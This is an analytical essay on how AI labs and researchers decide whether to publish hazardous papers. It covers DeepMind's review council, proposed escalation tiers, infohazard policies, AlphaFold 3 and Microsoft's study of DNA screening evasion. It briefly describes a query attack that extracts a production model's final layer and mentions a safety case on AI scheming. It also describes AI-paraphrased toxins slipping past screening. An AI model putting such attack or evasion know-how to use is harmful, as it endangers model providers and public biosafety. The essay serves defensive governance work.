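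The division is least clear for technical reports, the long papers that describe a new model. The Launch Review forum approves the model, but its published role does not cover the report's text. A researcher who wants to include an awkward test result cannot tell from public documents whose permission they need.

### Whether the RSC can block a paper

No known public source says that the RSC can block a paper or describes a way to appeal its decisions. The strongest statement of its authority concerns the release of models. *Imagen 3* (2024), a paper on an image generator, says that the council reviews a model's performance before launch "to make release decisions". This most naturally means that the RSC decides, but it could also mean that its review helps someone else decide.

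The second reading better fits earlier and later descriptions of the council. In 2023 the company told the British government that the RSC "makes recommendations". In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it called the council "our governance body" but wrote that it offers feedback and guidance and "informs release decisions". A few months later, Isaac and Larter wrote that the RSC works across teams to "implement" safeguards, which is more active than advising but still different from refusing a release.

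The company's standard description, in which the RSC advises teams, has barely changed since September 2024, when Belias's slide presentation *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* used almost the same words as the current website. The differences in other documents may therefore come from whoever drafted them. They are too slight to show that the council gained a veto in 2024 and lost it in 2025.

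Google DeepMind has written firmer rules for models than for papers. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company deals with severe risks from its most capable systems. According to an outside summary, ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company may not deploy a model broadly until a designated internal body has approved a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough. The company has published no equivalent rule for papers.

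The RSC might still be able to stop a paper in practice. If the chief operating officer chairs a meeting that advises against publication, a research lead is unlikely to submit the paper anyway. But the obstacle may then be Ibrahim's executive authority rather than the council's own. An author can try to persuade the research lead to depart from advice, but needs someone more senior to reverse an executive's order. The published descriptions of the RSC also leave out the embargo that the company reportedly placed on some papers in 2025, so an author can't tell from them whether the council can shorten or lift it.

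### The 2026 reorganisation

Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the leadership (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Kavukcuoglu was the first author of the 2022 account of AlphaFold's release, so he has publicly defended committee review of papers.

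Google also decided to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation, which runs lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the wider reorganisation to early September. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main AI model, were building. Google turned down some who asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind. The company argued that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

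Both sides have a point. Google itself used the staff's argument in April 2024, when *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving other responsibility teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

The move could affect the RSC even if its membership stays the same. Senior leaders with other jobs have to rely on assessments that staff prepare. If the staff who write those assessments now report to the lobbying organisation, they may have less access to the research and more reason to worry about how it looks. Google has not made clear whether these staff are among the 90. In late November 2026 Google DeepMind still listed Ibrahim and King as the council's co-chairs.

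### What the company keeps private

Apart from the co-chairs, the RSC's current members are not public. Google DeepMind has not published how many papers the council reviews each year, how many it has opposed, or how many authors changed or withdrew a paper after its review. It has not disclosed whether members vote, how many must attend, or whether the chief executive can overrule them. It has not publicly assured authors that they may attend the discussion, read the reasons for a decision, or receive an answer by a deadline. The company may well have internal rules on all of this that its employees can read.

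There are good reasons to keep some of it private. Attackers could use a list of papers refused as dangerous to work out where to look, even without the papers. Reviewers may speak less frankly if they expect their doubts to be reported in the press, and campaigners or colleagues might put pressure on members whose names are public. Authors who know exactly what triggers a refusal could write their papers to avoid it. The files would also contain trade secrets.

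These arguments mostly justify keeping the contents of individual cases secret, and give little reason to hide the procedure. An attacker learns nothing useful from a rule that five members must attend or that authors have ten days to reply. The risk of pressure on members is more serious, but the company has already accepted that risk for the co-chairs.

If Google DeepMind published the procedure, outsiders could criticise it precisely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It can be this specific because OpenAI has disclosed that power. Nobody outside Google DeepMind knows whether the RSC has the same weakness. Companies have a perverse incentive to disclose less, because openness attracts more specific criticism, but that is hardly a reason for Google DeepMind to keep its procedure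 unpublished.

DeepMind has benefited from this kind of openness before. It published a safety case arguing that an AI model was incapable of scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers would reject). This let Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) try out a process of external review and develop recommendations in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A DeepMind researcher clarified the main claim before they began, and they thanked the company for making the work possible. In 2022, DeepMind hoped that describing the IRC would help others, and asked for feedback.

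Figures on refusals would need careful interpretation, because a council that never refuses a paper might be powerless, or its authors might fix every problem beforehand. With AlphaFold 2, the important change came during consultation, and a simple count would have recorded only an endorsement. Google DeepMind would therefore need to report how many papers it changed, delayed and refused, and on which grounds. If the numbers were small enough to identify a particular project, it could combine several years.

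The company could also let a trusted outsider examine a sample of refused papers and report whether the stated reasons were sound, without revealing what the papers contained. It already shares proprietary models, data and ideas with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, under the agreement that Isaac and Larter describe. That agreement covers joint research and not the RSC's files, but a similar one could allow this kind of review.

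## Sorting papers and setting escalation thresholds

A council that meets every two weeks, as DeepMind's did in 2022, can read only a fraction of what a large lab writes. The lab therefore needs to sort papers first by how much review they require (triage) and set rules for passing a case to a more senior or more specialised decider (escalation). If the threshold for escalation is too low, the council spends its time on harmless papers while authors miss their deadlines, but if it is too high, a dangerous paper can leave the company after one quick reading.

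### Five tiers of review

The table shows one way to arrange the tiers. The time limits, in working days, are suggestions and do not come from any lab's rules.

| Tier | What brings a paper here | Who decides | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's questionnaire | Every paper | Nobody; the author answers questions | Same day | Answers, date and version of the draft |
| Trained first reader | Every completed questionnaire | A researcher from another team, who may clear the paper or send it up | 2 days | The choice, with a sentence of reasons |
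| Specialist | A possible hazard that the first reader cannot rule out | An expert in that hazard, who may clear the paper, ask for cuts or send it up | 10 days | The passages of concern, what they would let someone do, and what is already public |
| Council | A specialist who favours delay or refusal, or two reviewers who disagree | The members, by vote | 15 days | Each member's verdict, the reasons and any conditions |
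| Executive | A tied council, or a decision that commits the company beyond the paper | One named person, or a deputy | 5 days | Reasons, including those for departing from the council's advice |

Most papers would finish review in two days, but one that went through every tier could take 32 working days, about three times as long as the two weeks Google required in 2020. Researchers doing hazardous work would have to enter review well before a conference deadline, so they should fill in the questionnaire when they begin a project and again when they have a draft.

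A questionnaire works best when it asks for facts. An author who wants to publish will probably answer "no" to "Is this paper dangerous?", perhaps sincerely, but can hardly be wrong about whether the paper contains working attack code. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and research groups, offers two less obvious questions in its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The white paper encourages authors to consider what their own contribution newly makes possible, because risks common to a whole field produce generic answers. It also asks them to report how much computing power they used, which helps others estimate what a malicious group would need to build something similar.

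The first reader only has to notice a possible problem, and someone else can work out how serious it is. So the first reader in the table can't refuse a paper, because a fifteen-minute reading isn't enough to justify rejecting a year's work. The specialist, typically an expert in biology or computer security, has time to check whether the worrying part is already in a textbook.

Each escalation also adds people who know the dangerous details. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, gives an example. If 30 people each have a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do so is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%. A paper that reached the top of the table might gain eleven readers: the first reader, two specialists, seven council members and an executive. At 99% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them leaks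 it. These percentages are only illustrative, but they are a reason to give the council a summary without the most dangerous passages and to keep those passages out of the general record of decisions.

### What should trigger escalation

A topic list, such as Google's list of "sensitive topics", is the easiest trigger to use. Anyone can apply it, and authors know in advance what to expect. But a list that includes "pathogens" will catch a paper on predicting malaria outbreaks, and any list will miss a hazard that nobody had thought of when writing it. Topic lists also work poorly for basic research. Partnership on AI contrasts a new method for training models, which has too many possible uses to list, with software that predicts people's social or economic behaviour, which has fewer uses that are often high-stakes.

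A capability threshold depends on what a reader could do with the paper. A lab might escalate any method that defeats a widely used safeguard more than half the time, whatever the paper's subject. This avoids escalating harmless papers on alarming topics, but someone must measure the capability first, and a theoretical paper may offer nothing to measure. The threshold can also be too broad. Conjecture presumed that any new technique for training networks faster was hazardous, which at a large AI lab could include much of the year's research. Partnership on AI also warns that even an incremental improvement might lead people to widely adopt a technology with known harmful uses.

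Disagreement between reviewers is a useful trigger for escalation because it tends to identify borderline papers. In the earlier voting model, two independent judges would disagree about a slightly harmful paper 43% of the time, but about a clearly beneficial one, two standard deviations above zero, only about 4% of the time. The trigger still misses the 10% of cases in which both judges wrongly approve the slightly harmful paper, and it misses more if they tend to make the same mistakes. It can also escalate papers unnecessarily, since reviewers often disagree about a paper's quality, which doesn't require a specialist to resolve. It also requires two reviewers to read every paper.

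Irreversibility is a poor trigger for escalation by itself because nearly every publication is irreversible. Conjecture told its staff to assume that anything they had made public would stay public. A more useful criterion is how much a release adds to what people can already get. Working code usually adds more than a description of the same method, so a lab could escalate a paper with code on a weaker suspicion of harm.

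Finally, authors can ask for more review, and may point out a hazard that no list covers. Some will be overcautious, but the first reader can deal with their requests quickly. The bigger problem is that authors with the strongest reasons to publish are the least likely to ask. Partnership on AI observes that researchers may fear losing funding, or being overtaken by a rival while their paper waits in review. It recommends that research leaders publicly support people who point out risks. A lab could also promise an answer within a fixed time, so that asking for review delays a paper by days rather than months.

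### Procedures that start from secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, adopted a simple threshold. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

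MIRI argued that nobody could reliably predict which theoretical insights about safe AI would also help people build more powerful AI. Its example was probability theory, which cannot sort photographs of cats by itself but was central to developing the methods that can. Another reason for its new policy was that some of its researchers had been holding back from promising ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Under the policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues before considering whether to publish it.

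MIRI expected this to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting researchers, raising money and getting outside feedback would be harder, and other safety researchers would lose the benefit of its work. MIRI also conceded that the longer it waited to publish a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely someone was to duplicate it.

A blanket default against release is easier to defend at MIRI, a small institute whose early ideas, by its own account, were of little practical use to most AI researchers. A lab with hundreds of harmless papers a year would have to make a case for releasing each one. MIRI also did not specify in its announcement who decides on release, by when, or how large the expected benefit must be, which are the details an author would most want to know.

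The policy may still be in force. A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, wrote that the institute had adopted its closed-by-default stance "years ago", and did not mention dropping it. But the policy now has less research to cover. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI gave less support to the research programmes it had begun in 2017, and in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) it named public communication and policy change as its new top priority.

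Conjecture's policy is much more specific about who decides. It covers one kind of hazard, information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and explicitly excludes reputational and public relations concerns. Examples include code, techniques and theories that help train networks faster, as well as letting outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in a technique already in the literature, since this could draw attention to it.

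When a project begins, its leader and an "infohazard coordinator" discuss what it covers, who already knows about it and who should know. They then classify it as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project and only specified groups about a private one, but anyone may know about a public one. Secret and private projects each need an access document that lists who knows and what they may discuss more widely. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive.

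Anyone may ask the coordinator to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator normally has to agree. The burden of proof falls on the coordinator who wants to refuse. Leaving secrecy is much harder:

- To move a project from secret to private, every member and the coordinator must agree.
- To move it from private to public, every member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve.
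- To add a person to a secret, a member first consults the project leader and then gives the others a chance to object. If anyone does, the coordinator decides. If nobody does, the coordinator can still veto the addition, but is supposed to do so only on the basis of private information.

Every member can veto publication, so the policy is vulnerable to the spoiling that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Members who want credit for their work may instead be biased toward publishing. The outside advisers, the policy's most original feature, could correct either bias. Conjecture was considering well-known safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky for the role, but had not confirmed anyone when it published the policy.

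The policy has two weaknesses as a model for publication review. It gives the coordinator no deadline, so a request to publish could wait indefinitely behind a busy chief executive's other work. It also tells staff to share information about secret and private projects orally where possible, which makes leaks less likely but leaves little evidence of why a project stayed secret. The access document records who knew about a project and what they could share, but not the reasons for decisions.

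Conjecture named colleagues to take over as coordinator if Leahy was absent, and the first of them would judge the case if Leahy was accused of an intentional leak. Another version of the policy from the same month, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), lists successors by job title, which is better because the list stays accurate when people leave. The company also planned to review the policy every quarter with all its staff. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, so the policy probably no longer governs much active research.

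### Procedures that escalate selected work

Facebook instead assumed that most research was routine. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) described a system in which employees had to propose each project to a research lead before starting it. The lead, an expert in the relevant field with training in research ethics, could quickly approve ordinary product tests, such as changing the colour of a button. Everyone who did research also took a course on the review process.

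A lead had to send a proposal to an extended review group if it focused on a particular population, such as people of a certain age, or on a deeply personal subject. The lead could also refer any other proposal, and Jackman wrote that the company tended "to err on the side of over-inclusion". This discretion partly makes up for gaps in a topic list. Facebook's earlier guidelines had also required further review for any collaboration with an academic, which Jackman's account does not mention. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it selects proposals by who does the research rather than by risk.

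The extended group had five experts, whose combined experience covered research, ethics, law and policy, and it often consulted others inside and outside the company. Research could begin only when the whole group agreed that the benefits were clear and the possible downsides had been addressed. Each member therefore had a veto, but the group probably blocked fewer good proposals than the five independent judges in the earlier voting model would, because its members could discuss a proposal and ask for changes while they were still easy to make. Jackman did not report how often the group refused proposals or how long it took to decide.

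Facebook designed this process mainly to protect the people its researchers studied, so it would not necessarily have caught a paper that treated its participants well but contained a method useful to criminals. Jackman and a colleague, Lauri Kanerva, also described the process in a law review article. They argued that existing ethical guidelines do not always fit research in companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. It is unclear whether Facebook, now Meta, still uses the 2016 procedure.

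In its voluntary 2021 recommendations, Partnership on AI calls for scrutiny in proportion to a paper's contribution. A small improvement may need only a short statement that cites an earlier discussion of the risks, while a major advance or a new kind of application needs a fuller statement. Partnership on AI also asks conferences to have peer reviewers assess whether authors have thought seriously about the consequences, and to use a separate process to decide whether the risk justifies withholding the paper. A lab can divide these judgements in the same way, giving one to its scientific approver and the other to its first reader.

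Outsiders know less about how today's largest labs review papers. Anthropic decides on all releases case by case and has a "formal infohazard review procedure" for difficult ones, according to an undated statement quoted in *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, a LessWrong discussion. The quotation doesn't specify who decides or by when. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's 2026 Frontier Safety Framework are more recent and more detailed, but they set thresholds for models, not papers.

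### An invented example

Suppose a lab writes 1,000 papers a year, of which 10 are hazardous. All the numbers in this example are invented. The lab can choose between a wide screen, which catches 90% of hazardous papers and wrongly flags 8% of the others, and a narrow one, which catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. A first reader spends 15 minutes on each paper. Every flagged paper then takes six hours of specialist time and is held for ten working days.

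| | Wide screen | Narrow screen |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous papers sent up | 9 | 7 |
| Harmless papers sent up | 79 | 20 |
| Hazardous papers missed | 1 | 3 |
| Hazardous share of papers sent up | 10% | 26% |
| First reader's hours | 250 | 250 |
| Specialists' hours | about 530 | about 160 |
| Total delay, in working days | about 880 | about 270 |

The wide screen catches two more hazardous papers a year. Catching each one takes about 185 extra hours of specialist time and adds 305 days of delay, spread over about 30 papers. The extra work and delay are justified if a missed paper could help someone start an epidemic, but hard to justify if it would slightly improve a common type of spam. A lab could reasonably use the wide screen for biology and the narrow one for most other subjects.

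The delay would grow if the specialists could not keep up. If they can finish only 50 papers a year, they could review all 27 that the narrow screen flags, but 38 of the wide screen's 88 would still be waiting at the end of the year. The last of these would wait about nine more months. Conference deadlines could cause a backlog even if there were enough specialists for the year's total. If a third of the wide screen's flagged papers arrived in the same two weeks, reading them would take about 176 hours, more than two full-time specialists could work in that time.

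The specialists will also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the hazardous papers that reach them, the wide screen and the specialists together stop only 81%, or about eight of the ten. Each further tier that can clear a paper adds another chance of releasing a hazardous one, which is a good reason not to send every flagged paper through all the tiers.

Two narrow screens can outperform one wide one. If each catches 70% of hazardous papers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, and their mistakes are independent, escalating every paper that either one flags will catch 91% of the hazardous papers. Only about 48 papers in total will be escalated, compared with 88 for the wide screen. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because an author who describes the work vaguely may get past both a topic list and a questionnaire. The mistakes of a questionnaire and a reader who looks at the paper itself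 should be closer to independent than those of two word lists.

### Signs that triage is failing

In some labs, reviewers will escalate everything because they fear being blamed for clearing a hazardous paper. The signs are a rising share of escalated papers and a council that releases nearly all of them unchanged. If the invented lab sent all 1,000 papers to specialists, the specialists would need 6,000 hours a year, which is more than three full-time jobs. They would also see 99 harmless papers for every hazardous one, which makes it hard to stay attentive. The lab can use its records to find any trigger that has led to, say, 50 escalations and no changes, and then narrow or remove it.

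The opposite failure, flagging too few papers, is harder to see, because a lab with few flags may have had no hazardous papers. The number of flags is some evidence, since the narrow screen should send up about seven papers a quarter and would send up none by chance only about once in 800 quarters. Rereading a sample of cleared papers is not very informative, because the narrow screen misses three hazardous papers a year and a random 5% sample of the cleared ones would have only a 14% chance of including any of them. A better test is to give first readers some old or invented papers that specialists know to be hazardous. They should catch about 18 out of 20 with the wide screen and about 14 with the narrow one.

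Authors may also reword a paper to avoid a trigger. A reviewer might notice that a listed term has disappeared from a team's abstracts while the team continues the same experiments, or that a screening answer changed from "yes" to "no" between two drafts with the same method. The lab can detect this only if it keeps earlier versions. But some changes made to avoid review are improvements. An author who removes attack code so that the paper will pass has probably made the change a specialist would have requested. The first reader should therefore check whether the author has changed what someone could do with the paper or only its wording.

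Late review is the easiest failure to measure, since the lab only has to compare the date of each review with the submission deadline, as the employee group did at Google. By the deadline the authors have done all the work, so a reviewer who objects can offer little except cuts, delay or refusal. Facebook reviewed proposals before research began, Conjecture assigned a level when it started a project, and Partnership on AI recommends discussing consequences while researchers are still forming their ideas. But a project that looks harmless at an early review may still produce dangerous results, so the author should answer the same questions again at the draft stage, and the first reader should compare the two sets of answers.

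## Getting biosecurity and cybersecurity expertise

A first reader who suspects a hazard has to send the paper to someone who can judge it, and an AI lab may employ few people who can judge biological hazards. Machine-learning reviewers can tell whether a protein-design model works as its authors claim, but usually not whether a laboratory could make the proteins it designs or whether they would do anything once made.

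Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist who engineers proteins with AI, said in a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast that anyone can look at a generated picture and decide that a model shouldn't produce such things, but that people can't make the same judgment by looking at a protein sequence.

An inexperienced reviewer can also be too cautious. One who suspects an attacker behind every paper on toxins would hold back a lot of medical research. Twist Bioscience, a large manufacturer of made-to-order DNA, has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). James Diggans, the company's head of biosecurity, took this as a sign that very few people are trying to misuse biology. But the figure counts only the orders that Twist noticed.

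AI labs know more about software than about biology, so they can judge many cybersecurity papers themselves. But other companies hold some of the relevant facts. For example, only the maker of a faulty program is likely to know how many customers run it and how long a fix will take.

### Where labs can find specialists

Most of the entries in this table are inferences from each adviser's position. A clearance is a government's permission to see classified information.

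| Source | Speed | Access to secrets | Conflict of interest | Spread of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff specialists | Hours or days | Whole paper; often no clearance | The lab pays and promotes them | Very little |
| Contracted consultants | Weeks, or days under a standing contract | Whatever the contract allows | They want the next contract | A few people |
| Outside panel | Weeks or months | Often a summary | Members may be rivals or partners | Wide, if everyone sees the details |
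| Government body | Hard to predict | May know of classified threats | The agency has aims of its own | Into an agency the lab doesn't control |
| Third party that controls access | Slow to set up, quicker afterwards | Holds the withheld material | Depends on its funders | To every approved applicant |

Staff specialists are the obvious people to ask first, and a lab that often writes about biology should hire some. They can read a draft the same afternoon and already know what the lab's models can do. But they work for the company, so they are not independent, which matters most when a finding would embarrass it.

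Consultants suit a lab that needs a particular skill a few times a year. CEPI, an organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, brought in the research institute RAND to identify ways people might misuse its AI platform for pandemic preparedness. A lab could commission similar work on a whole line of research and use the results to judge individual papers.

A government body may be the only adviser that knows what attackers are currently attempting. But it may be unable to explain its advice to an author who lacks a security clearance, so the author would have to accept an objection without hearing the reason. Some agencies also exploit software flaws themselves, so they could prefer that a flaw stay secret.

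Each extra reader of a hazardous paper might leak it, so a lab should show the method only to the few advisers who need it. It should ask the rest only a general question, such as whether a tool with certain abilities would help an attacker.

Jacob Beal, a scientist at the defence contractor RTX BBN who worked on the Microsoft study described below, had a sensible test for choosing those few. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that it could include anyone who already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within hours. Telling such a person adds little risk, and they are likely to give good advice.

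Experts can also help without reviewing individual papers. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies help develop general criteria for cutting or delaying dangerous details. A lab's own staff could then apply the criteria and consult outsiders only in unclear cases.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and how they interact with other molecules, including DNA and drugs. The company announced it in May 2024 with a paper in *Nature*. A separate document, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, by Griffin, Howard and colleagues, explains the company's safety review.

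Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts over the whole of AlphaFold's development, in fields from DNA synthesis and virology to national security. They may include the 30 or more people who advised on AlphaFold 2. Staff worked with outside experts to assess the likely risks and benefits, and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed their assessment.

The assessment compared AlphaFold 3 with existing data and tools. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 200,000 structures found by experiment, includes proteins from viruses and other pathogens, and scientists could already use other prediction programs. Griffin and colleagues concluded that the new model did not materially increase the risk and that the company could release it safely.

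Google DeepMind nevertheless withheld the code. Scientists could use most of the model's abilities for free through a website, which blocked a small number of viral protein sequences. Griffin and colleagues presented this filter as an experiment that might inform safeguards for more powerful models.

Critics objected because *Nature* normally requires authors to make their code available. Ten scientists wrote a letter of complaint to the journal, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by 28 May, according to *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, an opinion article in Undark by Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in protein engineering. Pushmeet Kohli, who led Google DeepMind's science work, had said the company restricted access for a commercial reason, to avoid compromising drug discovery at its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared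 to suggest that the reasons were biosecurity and ethics, but Johnson pointed out that Google DeepMind had never said so.

Johnson's criticism is persuasive. If the model adds no material risk, it is hard to see why biosecurity would require hiding its code. A user with the code could remove the filter, but Griffin and colleagues did not argue that AlphaFold 3 needed a filter to be safe. Kohli's commercial explanation fits the company's assessment better.

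Griffin and colleagues did not name the experts or publish their advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone asked the experts about the code. Consulting them may have lent authority to a decision they had no part in. Google DeepMind could have avoided this by publishing a paragraph on what it asked the experts and what they answered, without naming anyone.

The company had been clearer about its reasons for withholding parts of AlphaMissense, a 2023 model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. It released the code but kept back parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses, according to the paper. Undark reports that an anonymous outside biosafety expert helped assess the decision. Readers could at least see the company's reason and dispute it.

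After the protests, Kohli promised to make AlphaFold 3 available for academic use within six months. Google DeepMind released the code that November and let academics apply for the trained model.

By 2026 Google DeepMind was working with outside specialists more regularly. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), published in July, announced a programme to help society prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It reported more than 15 partnerships over the previous 12 months with government bodies, biosecurity organisations and research groups. The company's own biologists and security experts work with outside partners to identify threats and test its models against them.

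Existing partnerships could speed up publication review, because a lab can call someone it already knows instead of negotiating a confidentiality agreement before a conference deadline. But the announcement describes work on models and outbreaks and gives partners no role in reviewing papers. Some partners also receive access to Google's models, which the company classes as "low-risk" restricted releases, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). An adviser who depends on that access may hesitate to criticise Google.

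### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

Microsoft's case is better documented, partly because the people involved have described their disagreements. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, was preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Wittmann used freely available AI tools to rewrite a well-known toxic protein in thousands of ways, changing its sequence while trying to preserve its shape. DNA synthesis companies screen orders largely by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, so they might miss the rewritten versions.

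Horvitz and Wittmann could not find out by themselves whether screening software would catch the new versions, so they approached the leaders of two manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The companies' software missed them. Horvitz and Wittmann then quietly showed their report to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. A White House biosecurity official called the problem the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a cybersecurity term for a flaw that defenders don't know about and have had no time to fix.

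Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security executives, who pointed the team to the emergency-response procedure that companies use for serious software flaws. The team kept the problem confidential, recruited people who could repair the screening software, and told the wider industry once it had a fix.

| Date | Who learned of the finding | Time since first report |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann write an internal report | None |
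| Following months | Two DNA manufacturers, trusted contacts, then a team of specialists | Up to 9 months |
| About July 2024 | DNA companies worldwide, through their industry consortium | About 9 months |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint with sensitive details removed | About 14 months |
| 2 October 2025 | Readers of *Science*, with more detail; approved researchers can request the rest | 23 months |

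*The Paraphrase Project*, the project's page on Horvitz's website, gives the starting date. Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two. This early patch dealt with one toxin, so the team then tested 72 proteins to see whether the patches worked more generally. The preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reported that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the rewritten proteins judged most likely to work.

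Secrecy made sense for the first nine or ten months, because an attacker who read about the flaw could have used it before the repairs were ready. The rest of the delay is harder to defend. By Wittmann's account, the team wrote its first paper within a month, then took between a year and a half and nearly two years to work out what to publish and how. Some of that time overlapped with the repairs, but the team spent much of it inventing a procedure.

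The experts they consulted disagreed. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), said that some wanted such information kept secret because an engineered epidemic could be catastrophic. Others thought nobody could build defences without it. The authors settled on a compromise and submitted the paper to *Science*, whose peer reviewers then asked for some of the sensitive details the authors had removed.

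The authors responded by dividing the material. For each part, Alexanian said, they asked what harm someone might do with it and whether making it public would change the risk at all. This let them restore a good deal of what they had left out of the preprint. They withheld three kinds of material, in increasing order of concern: the rewritten sequences, the same sequences marked to show which ones the screening software had caught, and the code for the whole process.

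IBBIS now decides who may see the restricted material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can lift the restrictions if the danger fades, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer do the job.

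Alexanian said that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should qualify. Rejected applicants receive a list of the reasons and may dispute them. This is considerably more than Google gave Timnit Gebru, but it is an appeal only if someone outside the original committee considers the reply.

IBBIS is not completely independent of the paper's authors. Alexanian helped write the paper, as did employees of several companies that make or use screening software, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the access programme permanently. But because the money is an endowment, IBBIS doesn't need to please Microsoft every year to keep the programme going. A committee member with no connection to the paper would be the best person to judge an application from one of its critics.

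The case is also weak evidence of what would happen to an ordinary researcher. Nobody at Microsoft had much reason to stop the study, because Horvitz was one of the company's most senior people, the flaw was in other companies' systems, and the work made Microsoft look conscientious.

Outside scientists generally praised the study. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, wondered which vulnerabilities remained undiscovered. He also noted that the team had not made any of the proteins to see whether they worked, but recognised that treaties against biological weapons might rule out that experiment. An author or reviewer may therefore have to make a decision about a hazard when nobody can safely test how serious it is.

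Most of the team used the same arrangement again in July 2026. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the updated software could recognise rewritten sequences that a customer had cut into short pieces. They published the results openly and made the potentially hazardous data available only through IBBIS. Because the procedure already existed, they did not have to choose between publishing everything and inventing a new system.

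*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes matching the checks on users to the risk of each tool, so that the least dangerous tools need none. Other labs could apply the same principle to the data and code attached to a paper. It would not help when the paper's central idea is itself the hazard, because readers would learn the idea from the public version.

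### Coordinated disclosure and the default date

Software security researchers have long used a procedure called coordinated disclosure to publish flaws. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the party that can fix it, sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publishes once a fix is available or the deadline passes. This gives the affected company time to protect its customers but prevents it from keeping the flaw quiet indefinitely by doing nothing.

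A default publication deadline changes who has to act in publication review, because the paper comes out on that date unless someone with the authority to extend the deadline does so. A good rule would require that person to give a reason and a new date, for example a two-week extension because a security fix will be ready by then.

An early AI example is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind. They found that an outsider could recover the final layer of some commercial language models by sending the models carefully chosen queries. They extracted that layer from two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They got OpenAI's permission beforehand, warned every service they knew to be vulnerable and deleted the extracted data afterwards.

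OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder, and the researchers published the method. They left out one number, the size of a layer in a newer model, at OpenAI's request. Coordinated disclosure allowed researchers at one company to publish a weakness in a competitor's product with the competitor's cooperation, so it is a useful alternative to refusing publication outright, which Google DeepMind reportedly did with a later paper on a rival's vulnerabilities.

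Labs' more recent policies differ on whether to set a date for disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to repair them. In July 2025 it also began announcing, within a week of each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without revealing the flaw. OpenAI's June 2025 policy on flaws in other people's software left the timing of disclosure open by default. Anthropic's 2026 policy for flaws that its Claude models find sets a 90-day default, and the company normally waits about 45 days after a repair to publish technical details.

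An open-ended policy is easier on the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software and may receive more reports than they can handle, but it gives an author no date to rely on. These policies are written for reports of software flaws, so a lab would have to state separately that the same deadline applies to a paper about a flaw.

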